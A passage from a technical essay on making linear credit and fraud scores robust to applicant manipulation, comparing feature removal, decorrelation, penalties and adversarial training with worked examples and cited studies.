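Dividing by n makes sense if the adversary's budget grows with the number of features. Suppose a lender investigates any application in which more than 5% of the answers conflict with outside records. An applicant can falsify five answers out of 100 without being investigated, but none out of 10, so the share of altered answers is the right measure. An anomaly detector that averages deviations across all the features would have a similar effect.

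Most costs in lending and fraud don't depend on the number of features in the score. A forged payslip or a stolen card costs the same whether the score has 12 features or 100. An applicant who can afford two forged documents has the same budget against either score, so the lender should compare the unscaled totals. Bao and colleagues' objection also does little to weaken Zhang and colleagues' main comparison, which compares two selection methods at the same number of words, because any scaling would affect both equally.

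Bao and colleagues' second argument for their measure is that attacks on small models are easier to detect. They calculated a statistical distance between altered and genuine cases and found that it grew as they removed features. But the distance between two sets of genuine cases grew at roughly the same rate. The altered cases stood out more in absolute terms but not relative to ordinary variation, so it is unclear how much a detector would gain. They also compared whole groups of cases, whereas a lender has to judge one application at a time.

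The disagreement remains even without scaling, because different models do best under different budgets. For linear classifiers, *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) links sparser weights to better resistance when every feature can move a little. It also finds that a model using all the features can be nearly optimal under a Euclidean budget, given some assumptions about the data.

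### Cutting 100 features to 10

A small example shows how much the budget matters. The previous section's score, with 100 independent features and weights of 0.1, has a standard deviation of 1. Keeping only ten of the features, with the same weights, reduces it to 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32.

If the adversary can move every feature by 0.1, removing the features lowers leverage from 1.0 to 0.1 and relative leverage from 1.0 to 0.32. If the adversary can instead move any five features by one unit, leverage stays at 0.5, but relative leverage rises from 0.5 to 1.58 because the shorter score varies less among ordinary applicants. Enlarging all ten remaining weights by the same factor in a refit wouldn't change relative leverage in either case.

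The result is different when the discarded features are copies. Suppose the 100 features form ten independent groups of ten identical features. Keeping one feature from each group loses no information, and its weight becomes 1.0 to make up for the nine missing copies. Each honest applicant's score does not change.

| Score | Leverage, every feature by 0.1 | Relative leverage | Leverage, any five by one unit | Relative leverage |
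|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 independent features | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 of them, weights still 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 1.58 |
| Ten groups of ten copies | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| One from each group, weights 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.32 | 5.0 | 1.58 |

Removing the copies doesn't limit an adversary who can change every feature slightly, because their leverage stays at 1.0. It helps an adversary who can make five large changes, raising their leverage from 0.5 to 5. Forging a record now shifts the score by 1.0 instead of 0.1, because the record no longer has nine matching copies.

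This assumes that the adversary must change each copy separately. If one action changes all ten, as when several features come from the same stated income, five actions shift the score by 5 both before and after the removal. The developer can then drop the extra copies without affecting leverage. If the copies come from separate sources, comparing them can protect the lender better than adding them up, because an applicant who alters only one creates a mismatch.

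Leverage also doesn't measure the information lost by removing features. In another score from the previous section, defaulters were 0.3 standard deviations worse than other borrowers on every feature. Cutting that score from 100 features to 10 gives the following shares of defaulters who pass.

| What defaulters can change | 100 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.7% | 32% |
| Every feature by 0.1 | 31% | 44% |
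| Every feature by 0.2 | 69% | 56% |
| Any five features by one unit | 16% | 87% |

When each feature can change by 0.1, the short score performs worse even though its relative leverage is only a third as large, because its smaller shift doesn't make up for its much lower initial accuracy. The short score does better only when each feature can change by more than 0.15, which is half the gap between the groups and the threshold given by Tsipras and colleagues' rule.

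These ten features are no better than the ninety that the developer discarded. Real selection methods try to keep the best features, so they should lose less accuracy. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a single strong feature is enough for 95% accuracy, but that accuracy holds only if the adversary can't change the strong feature much. Someone who could forge it would fool the classifier almost every time, whereas moving one of the 900 weak features by two units would barely change their average.

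### Features the adversary can change

If a feature that applicants can manipulate is correlated with another feature, removing it moves much of its weight to the other. Suppose stated income has a weight of 0.5, stated savings have a weight of 0.2, and their correlation is 0.8. In a linear regression without income, the weight on savings would rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and logistic regression would behave similarly. If applicants can overstate each figure by 0.2, removing income lowers leverage only from 0.14 to 0.12 and relative leverage only from 0.21 to 0.20.

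Removing income would work well if the second feature were salary payments that the lender can see in the applicant's bank account. Leverage from forged figures would fall to zero, and the score would keep 80% of its original variance. Whether to drop income therefore depends on which feature takes over its weight.

Kaur, Patil and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Strategic Feature Selection*, a theoretical study motivated by healthcare. They find that excluding individual features only because they can be manipulated is generally suboptimal. They recommend choosing the features together with the strength of a ridge penalty, which shrinks all the weights towards zero. Modelers can often reduce the weight of a manipulable feature instead of dropping it, and a later section explains how.

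The benefit of removing features depends on which features carry the predictive information. In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked neural networks trained on public fraud and loan data, first allowing changes to any feature and then only to those a real attacker could plausibly control. On online payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset, this restriction cut the average number of successful valid attacks from 93.7 to 4.3. On Lending Club loans, the average rose from 2,071 to 2,832, so the features that borrowers control were enough to fool the model.

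Zeng and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the features that people can change overlap with those that predict the outcome. This suggests that removing changeable features would help little on the payment data, where attackers could hardly use them anyway. On the loan data, removing them could block many attacks, but it would probably also discard information the lender needs. Zeng and colleagues didn't measure that loss, because they restricted the attacker without removing features from the model.

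Niewzwaag and colleagues attacked a logistic regression for peer-to-peer loans by altering only changeable features, and its AUC fell from 0.904 to 0.862. A score without those features would be immune to this attack, but it would outperform the full score under attack only if its own AUC were above 0.862. A developer can check this by fitting a model without the changeable features.

Keeping only the features that are hard to change is risky as well. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) examines detectors of malicious PDF files and identifies "conserved" features, which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malicious code. One detector had about 6,000 features, eight of them conserved. When the researchers used the lasso to select eight features, only three were conserved, and the resulting linear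 classifier was easy to evade. Statistical selection favours features that separate past cases well, and some of those only reflect attackers' carelessness, such as leaving out a file's author name.

A classifier that used only the eight conserved features withstood every attack by the researchers' main evasion program, but it missed 11% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 4% of harmless ones, error rates the researchers considered impractical. Other attacks also got past classifiers of this kind. In one, the researchers rewrote keywords in an equivalent code that the feature-extraction software didn't recognise. This attack always defeated the version of another detector that used only conserved features. A version that kept all its features still caught 98% of the files after the researchers retrained it on simulated attacks that left the conserved features unchanged.

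A lender should check how it measures features it assumes are fixed, such as the age of the oldest account, because a score that depends on only a few such features is very vulnerable if one of them can be manipulated.

When attackers can change a feature in only one direction, the developer can be more selective about which features to remove. In the PDF experiments by Zhang and colleagues, attackers could add keywords but not remove them, and the secure selection method mainly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files. Bao and colleagues similarly suggest removing only features that indicate harmless behaviour. In card fraud, a count of small everyday purchases is a better candidate for removal than a count of recent declined payments, because the first is easy for a fraudster to increase and the second is hard to reduce.

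Felipe Almeida, writing on the engineering blog of the digital bank Nubank, calls dropping an exploitable feature the simplest solution but not necessarily the best. Alternatives include replacing it with older data from a trusted source, grouping its values into coarser bins, and substituting a neutral value. Almeida also suggests keeping a spare model without any manipulable features to switch to during an attack. The post is evidence of what engineers do, but it gives no measurements of how well any of these steps worked. Almeida considers frequent retraining the only sustainable defence at scale.

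The spare model is attractive because it reduces accuracy only while the lender is using it. But someone has to notice the attack before the lender can switch to it, and defaults on manipulated loans may take months to appear.

### A procedure for removing features

The following order keeps the separate reasons for removal apart. It starts from the full score and the feature table.

1. Calculate leverage and relative leverage under every budget that the table supports. If applicants could plausibly either adjust many answers or forge a few documents, calculate both, because removal can improve one figure and worsen the other.

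2. Drop features whose weights are probably due to chance. One sign is that a weight changes direction when the developer refits the score on different samples of past cases. If accuracy on new cases stays the same without the feature, there is little reason to keep it.

3. For each remaining weak feature, compare half the gap between good and bad cases with the change the adversary can make. Consider removal if the change is larger and the budget is dense. Keep weak features that are fixed, and keep weak features generally if the main threat is a few large changes.

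4. For each manipulable feature, write down what the adversary would do if it were gone. Combine close substitutes into a total, and look for a verified feature that carries the same information. Then refit the score without the feature and calculate leverage again, since the weight may have moved to something just as easy to change.

5. For redundant features, find out whether one action changes them all. If it does, dropping the extras leaves leverage about the same. If they come from separate sources, keep them and compare them where possible. If their weights have opposite signs, merge them or drop one. Replacing them with uncorrelated combinations, known as principal components, is another option that the next section covers.

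6. Compare the old and new scores by the decisions they produce, both with and without manipulation. If a share q of defaulters manipulate their applications, the share of all defaulters who pass is

(1 − q) × (share passing without manipulation) + q × (share passing with manipulation).

When manipulation changes every feature by 0.2, the shares in the table above imply that the short score admits fewer defaulters than the long one only if more than about two thirds of defaulters manipulate their applications. The short score also refuses 32% of honest good borrowers, compared with 6.7% for the long score, so the lender should count the profit lost on those loans before deciding.

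## Handling correlated features

Decorrelation is the usual remedy for the large opposing weights that a fit can give to closely correlated features, but people use the word for four different operations:

- rotating the features into uncorrelated combinations, often followed by whitening, which rescales each combination to a standard deviation of 1
- dropping the combinations that vary least among ordinary cases
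- dropping one feature of a correlated pair
- keeping both features and shrinking their weights with a ridge penalty.

Rotation and whitening don't by themselves make a score harder to manipulate. The other three can, usually at some cost in accuracy.

Suppose a score uses income from a payslip, x₁, with a weight of 5, and income from last year's tax return, x₂, with a weight of −4. The two figures have a correlation of 0.95. Such weights may be partly chance, but they can also have a sensible cause, since a payslip that exceeds last year's tax return may mean a rising income. The same score is

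s = b + 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 4.5(x₁ − x₂),

so the gap between the figures counts nine times as much as their sum. An applicant who raises the payslip figure by 0.1 and lowers the tax figure by 0.1 gains 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The standard deviation of the score is √(25 + 16 − 2 × 5 × 4 × 0.95) = √3, or about 1.73, which makes the relative leverage 0.52.

If the applicant can only move both figures together, changing each by 0.1 gives a gain of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 with the same weights. Decorrelation would then reduce accuracy for almost no benefit, so it is worth checking the feature table for linked features before changing the score.

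### Rotating and whitening

An invertible linear change of features has the form z = Ax, where the matrix A has an inverse A⁻¹ that recovers the original features. Substituting x = A⁻¹z gives

s = b + w·x = b + v·z, with v = (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

With the weights converted in this way, every applicant keeps the same score. An adversary who changes the raw inputs by d changes the new features by Ad, and the score moves by

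v·(Ad) = wᵀA⁻¹Ad = w·d.

This is true of every change d, so the largest shift over any set of feasible raw changes stays the same. The spread of the score across ordinary cases and the relative leverage also stay the same.

Principal component analysis is the usual way to find the rotation. It picks the direction in which ordinary cases vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For the two income figures, the components are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, with variances of 1.95 and 0.05. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation, 1.40 and 0.22 respectively, which makes the converted weights 0.99 and 1.42.

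An analyst might let each whitened feature move by 0.1 and report a leverage of 0.1 × (0.99 + 1.42) = 0.24 instead of 0.9. The leverage is lower because the analyst has assumed a different adversary for the same score. Moving both whitened features by 0.1 raises the raw payslip figure by 0.115 and the raw tax figure by 0.083, which widens the gap between them by only 0.03. The original manipulation widens the gap by 0.2, which requires a move of 0.63 in whitened coordinates.

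The figure of 0.24 also depends on the choice of whitening. Whitened features stay white after any further rotation, and the same limit of 0.1 gives a leverage between 0.17 and 0.24, depending on the rotation. Rotation without rescaling is safer because it preserves Euclidean length, so a Euclidean budget carries over unchanged. A limit on each feature does not carry over, and allowing each unscaled component to move by 0.1 gives a leverage of 0.71.

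Public fraud data makes it hard to avoid testing combinations of changes that no real purchase could produce. In the card-payment data from the Université Libre de Bruxelles, 28 of the 30 inputs are principal components of confidential features. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fitted a logistic regression to these data and moved every input by 2.2 in the direction that made fraud look legitimate. The share of fraud that the model caught fell from 92% to 56%. In their worked example, the amount falls from 19.73 to 17.53, the time moves by 2.2 seconds, and all 28 components move by 2.2. Without the original features, an outsider can't tell whether any purchase could produce those components.

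The 56% is also doubtful as a worst case. Fok and colleagues found that larger changes did no further damage, but the amount an attacker can shift a linear score grows in proportion to the size of the changes allowed, so the share of fraud caught should have kept falling towards zero. One possible cause is that the attack follows the slope of the model's error, and a computer rounds that slope to zero when the model is almost certain of fraud. The attack would then leave the most obvious frauds unchanged.

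### Refitting with a penalty

The proof assumes that the developer converts the old weights. Refitting without a penalty doesn't change the scores, because logistic regression can produce the same ones from either set of features and has the same best fit. A ridge penalty can change them, because it adds a multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the error that the fit minimises, and squared weights depend on the units of the features.

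Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, worked this out for support vector machines. Fitting with a ridge penalty on transformed features z = Bx is the same as fitting on the raw features with the penalty

wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w.

(The published formula has B and Bᵀ in the opposite order.) Rotating the features doesn't change the ridge fit, because BᵀB is the identity matrix. It can change the lasso fit, because the sum of absolute weights depends on the direction of the axes. Whitening the features changes the ridge penalty to wᵀSw, where S is the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the score.

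In linear regression the effect is easy to calculate. If k is the strength of the penalty relative to the average squared error, ridge multiplies the weight on a component with variance λ by λ/(λ + k). Low-variance components therefore shrink most. After whitening, every component has a variance of 1 and they all shrink equally. Bhagoji and colleagues propose the opposite transformation, anti-whitening, which exaggerates the differences in variance before the fit. In its mildest version here, it multiplies each component by its standard deviation. With k = 0.05, the income score becomes:

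| Features used in the ridge fit | Weights on the raw figures | Leverage, each figure by 0.1 | Relative leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened | 4.76 and −3.81 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Raw or rotated | 2.74 and −1.76 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Anti-whitened | 0.71 and 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Whitening before a ridge fit makes the penalty shrink the whole score while leaving relative leverage unchanged, so it removes the protection that ridge would have given against an applicant who moves the figures apart. A stronger penalty on the raw figures, k = 0.5, gives weights of 0.81 and −0.01, so the tax return has almost no effect on the score.

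The best transformation for the fit depends on the budget, as Scetbon and Dohmatob show in *Robust Linear Regression* (2023). They study gradient descent stopped early, which behaves much like ridge. With unlimited data and a Euclidean budget, the best stopping point gives an error under attack at most 1.69 times the lowest possible. When the budget allows much more movement in some directions than in others, the method's error can be arbitrarily far from the lowest possible. Their counterexample has two uncorrelated features, one much easier to move than the other. The method shrinks both weights equally, when it should mainly shrink the weight on the feature that is easier to move.

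One remedy is to transform the features so that the limit on the adversary's changes is measured in Euclidean distance, and then fit the model to the transformed features. Whitening is the right transformation only if those changes must respect the normal correlations between features. An applicant who can forge the payslip and the tax return separately is not bound by those correlations, however strongly the two figures normally correlate, so that case needs a different transformation.

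### Dropping a component or a feature

Dropping the low-variance component removes the gap from the score and leaves 0.5(x₁ + x₂), which has a leverage of 0.1. Dropping the tax return and refitting moves part of its weight to the payslip. In a linear regression, the payslip's new weight is 5 − 4 × 0.95 = 1.2. The table compares both results with the earlier ridge fit on raw figures.

| Score | Weights | Leverage, each by 0.1 | Leverage, one figure by one unit | Correlation with the original score |
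|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rotated or whitened | 5 and −4 | 0.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Ridge, k = 0.05 | 2.74 and −1.76 | 0.45 | 2.74 | 0.95 |
| Tax return dropped | 1.2 and 0 | 0.12 | 1.2 | 0.69 |
| Low-variance component dropped | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.57 |

The gap accounts for 67.5% of the variance of the score (last column), even though it looks safe to drop because it accounts for only 2.5% of the total variance of the two features. Principal component analysis ranks directions by how much applicants vary along them, without using data on who repaid, so a low-ranked direction can still separate good borrowers from bad.

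Whether the loss matters depends on whether the large weight on the gap reflects a real relationship. In a linear regression with these two features, the standard error of that weight is √(1.95/0.05), or about 6.2, times that of the weight on the sum. Tanay and Griffin distinguish two kinds of vulnerability. In the first, a classifier relies on low-variance directions because this lowers the error rate, and the developer has to decide whether the accuracy is worth the vulnerability. In the second, it relies on them more than the most accurate classifier does, with no gain in accuracy. They attribute the second kind to overfitting with too weak a penalty, so ridge should come before anything more drastic.

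The best direct evidence for dropping principal components from a linear model comes from image classification. Bhagoji and colleagues trained linear support vector machines on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and found that many components with very little variance had large weights. A low-variance component needs a weight inversely proportional to its standard deviation to influence the score as much as a high-variance one, and an adversary can exploit that weight directly.

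They then kept only the top 80 components, retrained the classifier and attacked it with the shortest change that would alter each decision. The adversary knew about the transformation and could still change every pixel. The length of change needed to cause errors on half the digits rose from 0.16 to 0.95, while accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 91.5% to 90.6%. With changes of length 0.5, the share of digits misclassified fell from 99% to 20%.

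An adversary who designed the same changes against the original classifier, without knowing about the transformation, succeeded only 2% of the time. A lender who tests a decorrelated score with manipulations designed for the old one would therefore greatly overestimate its resistance to manipulation.

The gain was smaller on a second dataset, in which 561 features from smartphone sensors are used to classify whether someone is walking, sitting or lying down. Keeping 70 components raised the length of the change needed for 90% misclassification from 0.65 to 0.93 and lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. Dropping components and penalising weights have related effects, so a fair comparison would also include a support vector machine with a stronger penalty. The published trade-off curve for the digits uses only one penalty strength.

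Bhagoji and colleagues tested anti-whitening only on a neural network. For changes of length 1.5, it cut the share of successful attacks from 72% to 34%, while restricting the network to 40 components cut it to 39%. Accuracy on unaltered digits was 97.3% with anti-whitening and 96.7% with 40 components. Penalizing the use of low-variance directions more heavily seems to work a little better than removing them, but these percentages can't be assumed to hold for a scorecard.

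This work concerns dropping components, while the studies that favour keeping more features concern dropping features, so the two need not conflict, although Bao and colleagues describe them as contradictory. Dropping a component usually leaves every raw feature in the score, with weights that oppose each other less strongly. Dropping a feature leaves one fewer to dilute a forger's change. In the income example, forging one document by a full unit gains the forger 0.5 after a component is dropped and 1.2 after a feature is dropped.

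Dropping the component also has a practical drawback, because the lender must still collect and verify both documents. Converting the final weights back to the raw figures helps, because a refusal notice can then mention income instead of a principal component.

### Training against correlated changes

A developer can fit the model to manipulated cases that respect the correlations between features, instead of altering the features themselves. Erdemir and colleagues did this with the covariance-shaped budget from the section on computing leverage. They argue that equal budgets for every feature produce implausible applicants. In the German Credit data, for example, the loan amount and the repayment period have a correlation of 0.62, which changes made under equal budgets would not preserve.

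Their credit experiment used 1,000 loan applicants, 300 of them bad risks, and 12 of the 20 available features. They trained four-layer neural networks, altering 90% of the bad applicants during training and matching the average length of the changes across methods. They tested the networks on 155 bad applicants altered with the attack by Ballet and colleagues, which avoids features an expert would be likely to check. The covariance rows below use the covariance of either all applicants or only the good ones.

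| Changes used in training | Still refused, average length 0.3 | Still refused, average length 1 | Accuracy on unaltered cases, length 0.3 | Accuracy on unaltered cases, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal budget for every feature | 66.4% | 70.6% | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| Covariance of all applicants | 67.1% | 71.0% | 66.5% | 64.9% |
| Covariance of good applicants | 69.0% | 71.0% | 66.3% | 65.0% |
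| Larger budgets for features correlated with the outcome | 68.0% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 64.3% |

Without adversarial training, the network still refused 60% of the altered applicants, and its accuracy on unaltered cases was 69.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training itself, whichever budget was used. The largest advantage of a covariance budget over an equal one was 2.6 percentage points, or four of the 155 applicants. The method in the last row ignores correlations between features and does about as well, so it is hard to attribute this advantage to the covariance.

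Approving everyone in the full dataset would be right 70% of the time, about as often as the untreated network. As resistance to the attack rose, accuracy fell, and both changes would also occur if the networks had simply become more likely to refuse applicants. Erdemir and colleagues don't report separate error rates for good applicants in this experiment, so that explanation is hard to rule out.

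The spam results are stronger. The data included 31 features of Twitter accounts, such as the numbers of followers and followed accounts and the ratio between them. After training with changes of average length 1, the network with an equal budget caught 40% of the spammers altered by a standard gradient attack, while the network with a covariance budget caught 81%. Accuracy on unaltered accounts was also slightly higher with the covariance budget (87.6% against 86.5%). However, the attack did not take the correlations into account, and both models were neural networks rather than linear scores, trained on one set of accounts.

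More recent work mostly studies how attacks change when the altered data must look realistic. Niewzwaag and colleagues warn that unrestricted changes to Lending Club data easily create applicants who could not exist, which makes any claim about robustness hard to interpret. In *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, He, Stevens and colleagues (2025) measured how often a statistical outlier test detects altered applications. On German Credit, two standard attacks changed the decision for 88% to 100% of 152 applicants, depending on the attack and the model. The test flagged between 21% and 88% of the altered applications.

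He and colleagues also built an attack that compresses each applicant into eight numbers, alters those, and reconstructs the full application, so that features tend to change together as they do in the data. It fooled the credit models only 9% to 13% of the time, and the test flagged at most 5% of the results. They attribute the low success rate to the small dataset. With so few applicants to learn from, the reconstruction got only 74% of the categorical answers right. On a larger dataset of 11,430 websites, some of them phishing sites, the same method succeeded in 74% to 98% of 500 test cases, depending on the model. The test flagged 8% to 18% of those results, compared with every result of the standard attacks.

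*Shapes are not enough* (2026) tested an attack that had to preserve distance correlation, which also captures curved relationships, instead of ordinary correlation. Successful changes became harder to find, but part of the difference may be due to the smaller samples that the extra computation required.

None of these studies isolates the effect of decorrelation in a fraud or credit score that a lender or card issuer uses. Support for decorrelation in linear scores comes from the algebra, the image and sensor experiments, and whatever a lender can measure on its own data.

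### When the mismatch is the signal

When a payslip shows a much higher income than the tax return, the reason may be a promotion or a forgery. Dropping the low-variance component stops the score from responding to this gap in either case. The original score is arguably worse, since its weight of 4.5 on the gap means that a forged payslip improves the applicant's score.

Reversing the sign of that weight wouldn't solve the problem, because a linear score that penalises a gap in one direction rewards a gap in the other. If the score penalised high payslips, an applicant who knew this could gain by understating the payslip figure. The lender can avoid this by checking the absolute size of the gap separately and using a score that ignores the gap.

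The gap between the two income figures has a standard deviation of √(2 − 2 × 0.95), or about 0.32. Suppose the lender investigates any application with a gap of more than twice that, 0.63. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, the check flags:

| Change to the figures | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Payslip up by 0.1, tax return down by 0.1 | 9% |
| Payslip up by one unit | 88% |
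| Both up by one unit | 4.6% |

The check flags most single forgeries but rarely flags small adjustments, which gain so much with weights of 5 and −4, so it can't replace repairing the weights. An applicant whose figures agree can raise the payslip figure by 0.63 without a flag, which gains 3.2 in the original score and 0.32 in the score without the gap. Neither the check nor repaired weights help against someone who forges both documents consistently. The gain is then 1.0 in both scores, and only verification with the employer or the tax office would reveal the forgery.

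Before dropping a component, a lender should test whether it helps predict fraud. One way is to fit the reduced score on older applications, group newer ones by similar reduced scores, and compare the fraud rates for large and small gaps within each group. If the rates hardly differ, the lender loses little by dropping the component. A more formal test adds the gap and its absolute size to the model as two extra terms and checks whether they improve predictions on the newer applications. The absolute size matters because forgeries that shift the gap in opposite directions could cancel out in the plain gap term.

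Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for this test. If 1% of applicants raise the payslip figure by one unit, the variance of the gap rises only from 0.10 to about 0.11. The component still ranks last, and the loss would barely lower an AUC computed over all applicants. The lender should report results for confirmed fraud separately.

If investigators found most of the labeled fraud by looking for mismatched documents, the test will overstate the value of the gap, because forgeries without a mismatch will be counted as honest. Auditing a random sample of applications would correct for this, but the sample has to be large if fraud is rare. Defaults are easier to count, but they are a poor proxy for fraud, since some forgers repay and most defaulters presumably told the truth.

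A lender with too few confirmed cases can simulate some. It can take audited, honest applications, raise only the payslip figure by an amount within the feature table's limits, and count how many pass under the original score, the reduced score, and the reduced score with the separate check. It should then repeat the test with both figures raised. If most plausible forgeries raise both, checking against the second document offers little protection, and the lender would do better to find a figure that the applicant doesn't supply.

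## Fitting the weights against a stated budget

The ridge penalty in the income example lowered leverage without using any information about what applicants can change. A developer who has written down a budget can include the leverage in the fitting objective. This is adversarial training, and with a linear score it doesn't require generating altered applications.

### The worst-case loss

Logistic regression chooses the weights that minimise the average of ln(1 + exp(−m)) over past cases. Here m is the score if the borrower repaid and minus the score if the borrower defaulted, so it is the margin from a threshold of zero, with a minus sign for cases on the wrong side. The loss rises as m falls. The worst change to any case is therefore the one that moves its score as far as possible in the wrong direction, which lowers m by the leverage L. Adversarial training minimises the average of

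ln(1 + exp(L − m)).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this for a budget that lets every feature change by up to e, where L is e times the sum of the absolute weights. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues proved in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) that the same substitution works for any budget that limits a norm of the changes, and for other convex losses. Since L depends on the weights, large weights now raise the loss of every case.

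This looks like a lasso penalty, which also grows with the sum of the absolute weights, but a lasso adds the same amount however well the score does on a case. In the five-feature example, with weights of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 and an e of 0.25, L is 0.55. A lasso penalty of strength e would add 0.55 per case. The worst-case loss adds less:

| Margin m | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
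|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 5.55 | 0.55 |
| −1 | 1.31 | 1.74 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

A borrower far on the correct side of the threshold adds almost nothing to the training loss, because a shift of 0.55 wouldn't change the decision. As Goodfellow and colleagues note, the penalty can therefore fade once the model makes confident and correct predictions, whereas a lasso penalty never does. When they trained neural networks on handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with an e of 0.25, but a lasso penalty of 0.0025 on the first layer was already too strong. The gap should be smaller for a linear score, since a lasso overstates the possible damage more in a network with several layers.

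The difference can still be large when defaults are rare. If 5% of borrowers default and the weights are close to zero, the worst-case loss acts like a lasso penalty with a strength of about 0.095 × e, where 0.095 is the average probability the model gives to the wrong outcome. A developer who set the lasso strength to e would penalise the weights about ten times too heavily.

The formula also assumes that every case moves in the harmful direction, so even good borrowers lower their own scores, which no applicant wants to do. A lender can leave L out of the loss for borrowers who repaid and keep it for those who defaulted. Fitting can then reduce the loss partly by lowering the constant, which means refusing more honest applicants at the same threshold, so the lender should also track how many of them it refuses.

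Adding random noise to the training cases is a poor substitute for adversarial training, because random changes mostly cancel out in the score. In Goodfellow and colleagues' digit experiments, a neural network under attack had an error rate of 89.4% after ordinary training, 86.2% after training with each pixel randomly raised or lowered by e, and 17.9% after adversarial training.

### What an ordinary penalty protects against

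Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that for one kind of classifier, an ordinary penalty and protection against an adversary are exactly the same thing. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is 1 − m when m is below 1 and zero otherwise. Suppose an adversary can change the training cases, and the sizes of all the changes, measured by some norm, add up to at most c. Choosing the weights that minimise the largest total loss the adversary can cause is then equivalent to minimising

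total hinge loss on the unaltered cases + c × (dual norm of w).

The proof assumes that no linear classifier gets every training case right, so at least one case is on the wrong side whatever the weights. The adversary can use the whole budget on that case and raise its loss by c times the dual norm. Spreading the budget over several cases never raises the total loss by more than this, because a change of a given size raises a case's hinge loss by at most that size times the dual norm.

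The theorem requires that no linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, and that the adversary can move a case equally far in opposite directions. It also depends on the hinge loss. When m falls, the logistic loss always rises by a smaller amount, so with that loss a penalty only gives an upper bound on the damage.

For lenders, the most important condition is that all the cases share one budget. With 10,000 past applicants, a c of 100 lets the adversary move one applicant by 100 or every applicant by 0.01. Letting each of them move by 0.1 would take a c of 1,000. Xu and colleagues consider a separate budget for each case too pessimistic. That is reasonable for measurement noise, which rarely pushes every case in its worst direction at once. But applicants who manipulate their own forms don't share a budget, and many of them could make the same changes if the points table is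 published. So the penalty strength in an existing scorecard doesn't measure how much manipulation each applicant would need. The worst-case loss avoids this problem by giving each case its own budget.

### Matching the penalty to the budget

The theorem is still a good guide to which penalty to use. If the adversary can move every feature a little, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, so the matching penalty is the lasso, which sets some weights to zero. If the budget limits total movement, the matching penalty is on the largest absolute weight. It shrinks the largest weights until several are equal, without shrinking the small ones. If the budget is Euclidean, the matching penalty is on the Euclidean norm of the weights, which has much the same effect as ridge.

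The effect is easy to calculate in a linear regression with uncorrelated features. A lasso penalty subtracts the same amount from each of the five weights above, stopping at zero. A penalty on the largest weight lowers every weight above a cap to that cap. The table uses a subtraction of 0.2 and a cap of 0.4.

| | No penalty | Lasso | Penalty on the largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 |
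| Weight evenness | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Relative leverage, every feature by 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Relative leverage, total movement of 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

The two penalised scores have the same standard deviation, 0.75, and the same correlation with the original score, 0.96. They differ only in which adversary they resist. Each lowers relative leverage under its own budget and raises it under the other's. Ridge would multiply all five weights by the same factor and leave relative leverage unchanged under both budgets.

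Weight evenness here is the measure that Demontis and colleagues use, which is simpler than the one based on running totals:

E = (sum of absolute weights) / (n × largest absolute weight).

Evenness ranges from 1/n, when only one weight is nonzero, to 1, when all are equal in size. It is 2.2/(5 × 0.8) = 0.55 for the unpenalised weights and 1.2/(5 × 0.6) = 0.40 for the lasso weights. High evenness helps only if the adversary has a sparse budget.

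Some theory suggests that matching the penalty to the attack matters most when data are scarce. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) analysed linear classifiers trained adversarially with an additional penalty, assuming normally distributed features and a fixed ratio of cases to features. Penalising the dual norm of the attack could give considerably better accuracy than other penalties, both with and without an attack. With little data, the choice of penalty mattered more as the adversary's budget grew. Vilucchio and colleagues' later analysis of consistent attacks adds that the same penalty also limits changes that don't alter the true risk, since the leverage of those changes can't exceed the unrestricted leverage.

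### Spam, PDF files and Android apps

Demontis and colleagues tested five penalties on support vector machines. Three were the ones just described, on the Euclidean norm, the sum of the absolute weights and the largest absolute weight. The fourth was the elastic net, which combines lasso and ridge. The fifth was their own "octagonal" penalty, which combines the sum of the absolute weights with the largest absolute weight, so that a developer can trade some security for more zero weights.

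The spam data had 200 features, each recording whether a particular word was present, and the simulated spammer could add or remove a limited number of words. The PDF data had 114 keyword counts, which the attacker could raise but not lower. The experiment on each dataset used 500 examples for training and another 500 for testing, and was repeated five times. Performance was measured by the area under the ROC curve up to a 10% false positive rate, as the attacker was allowed to change more features.

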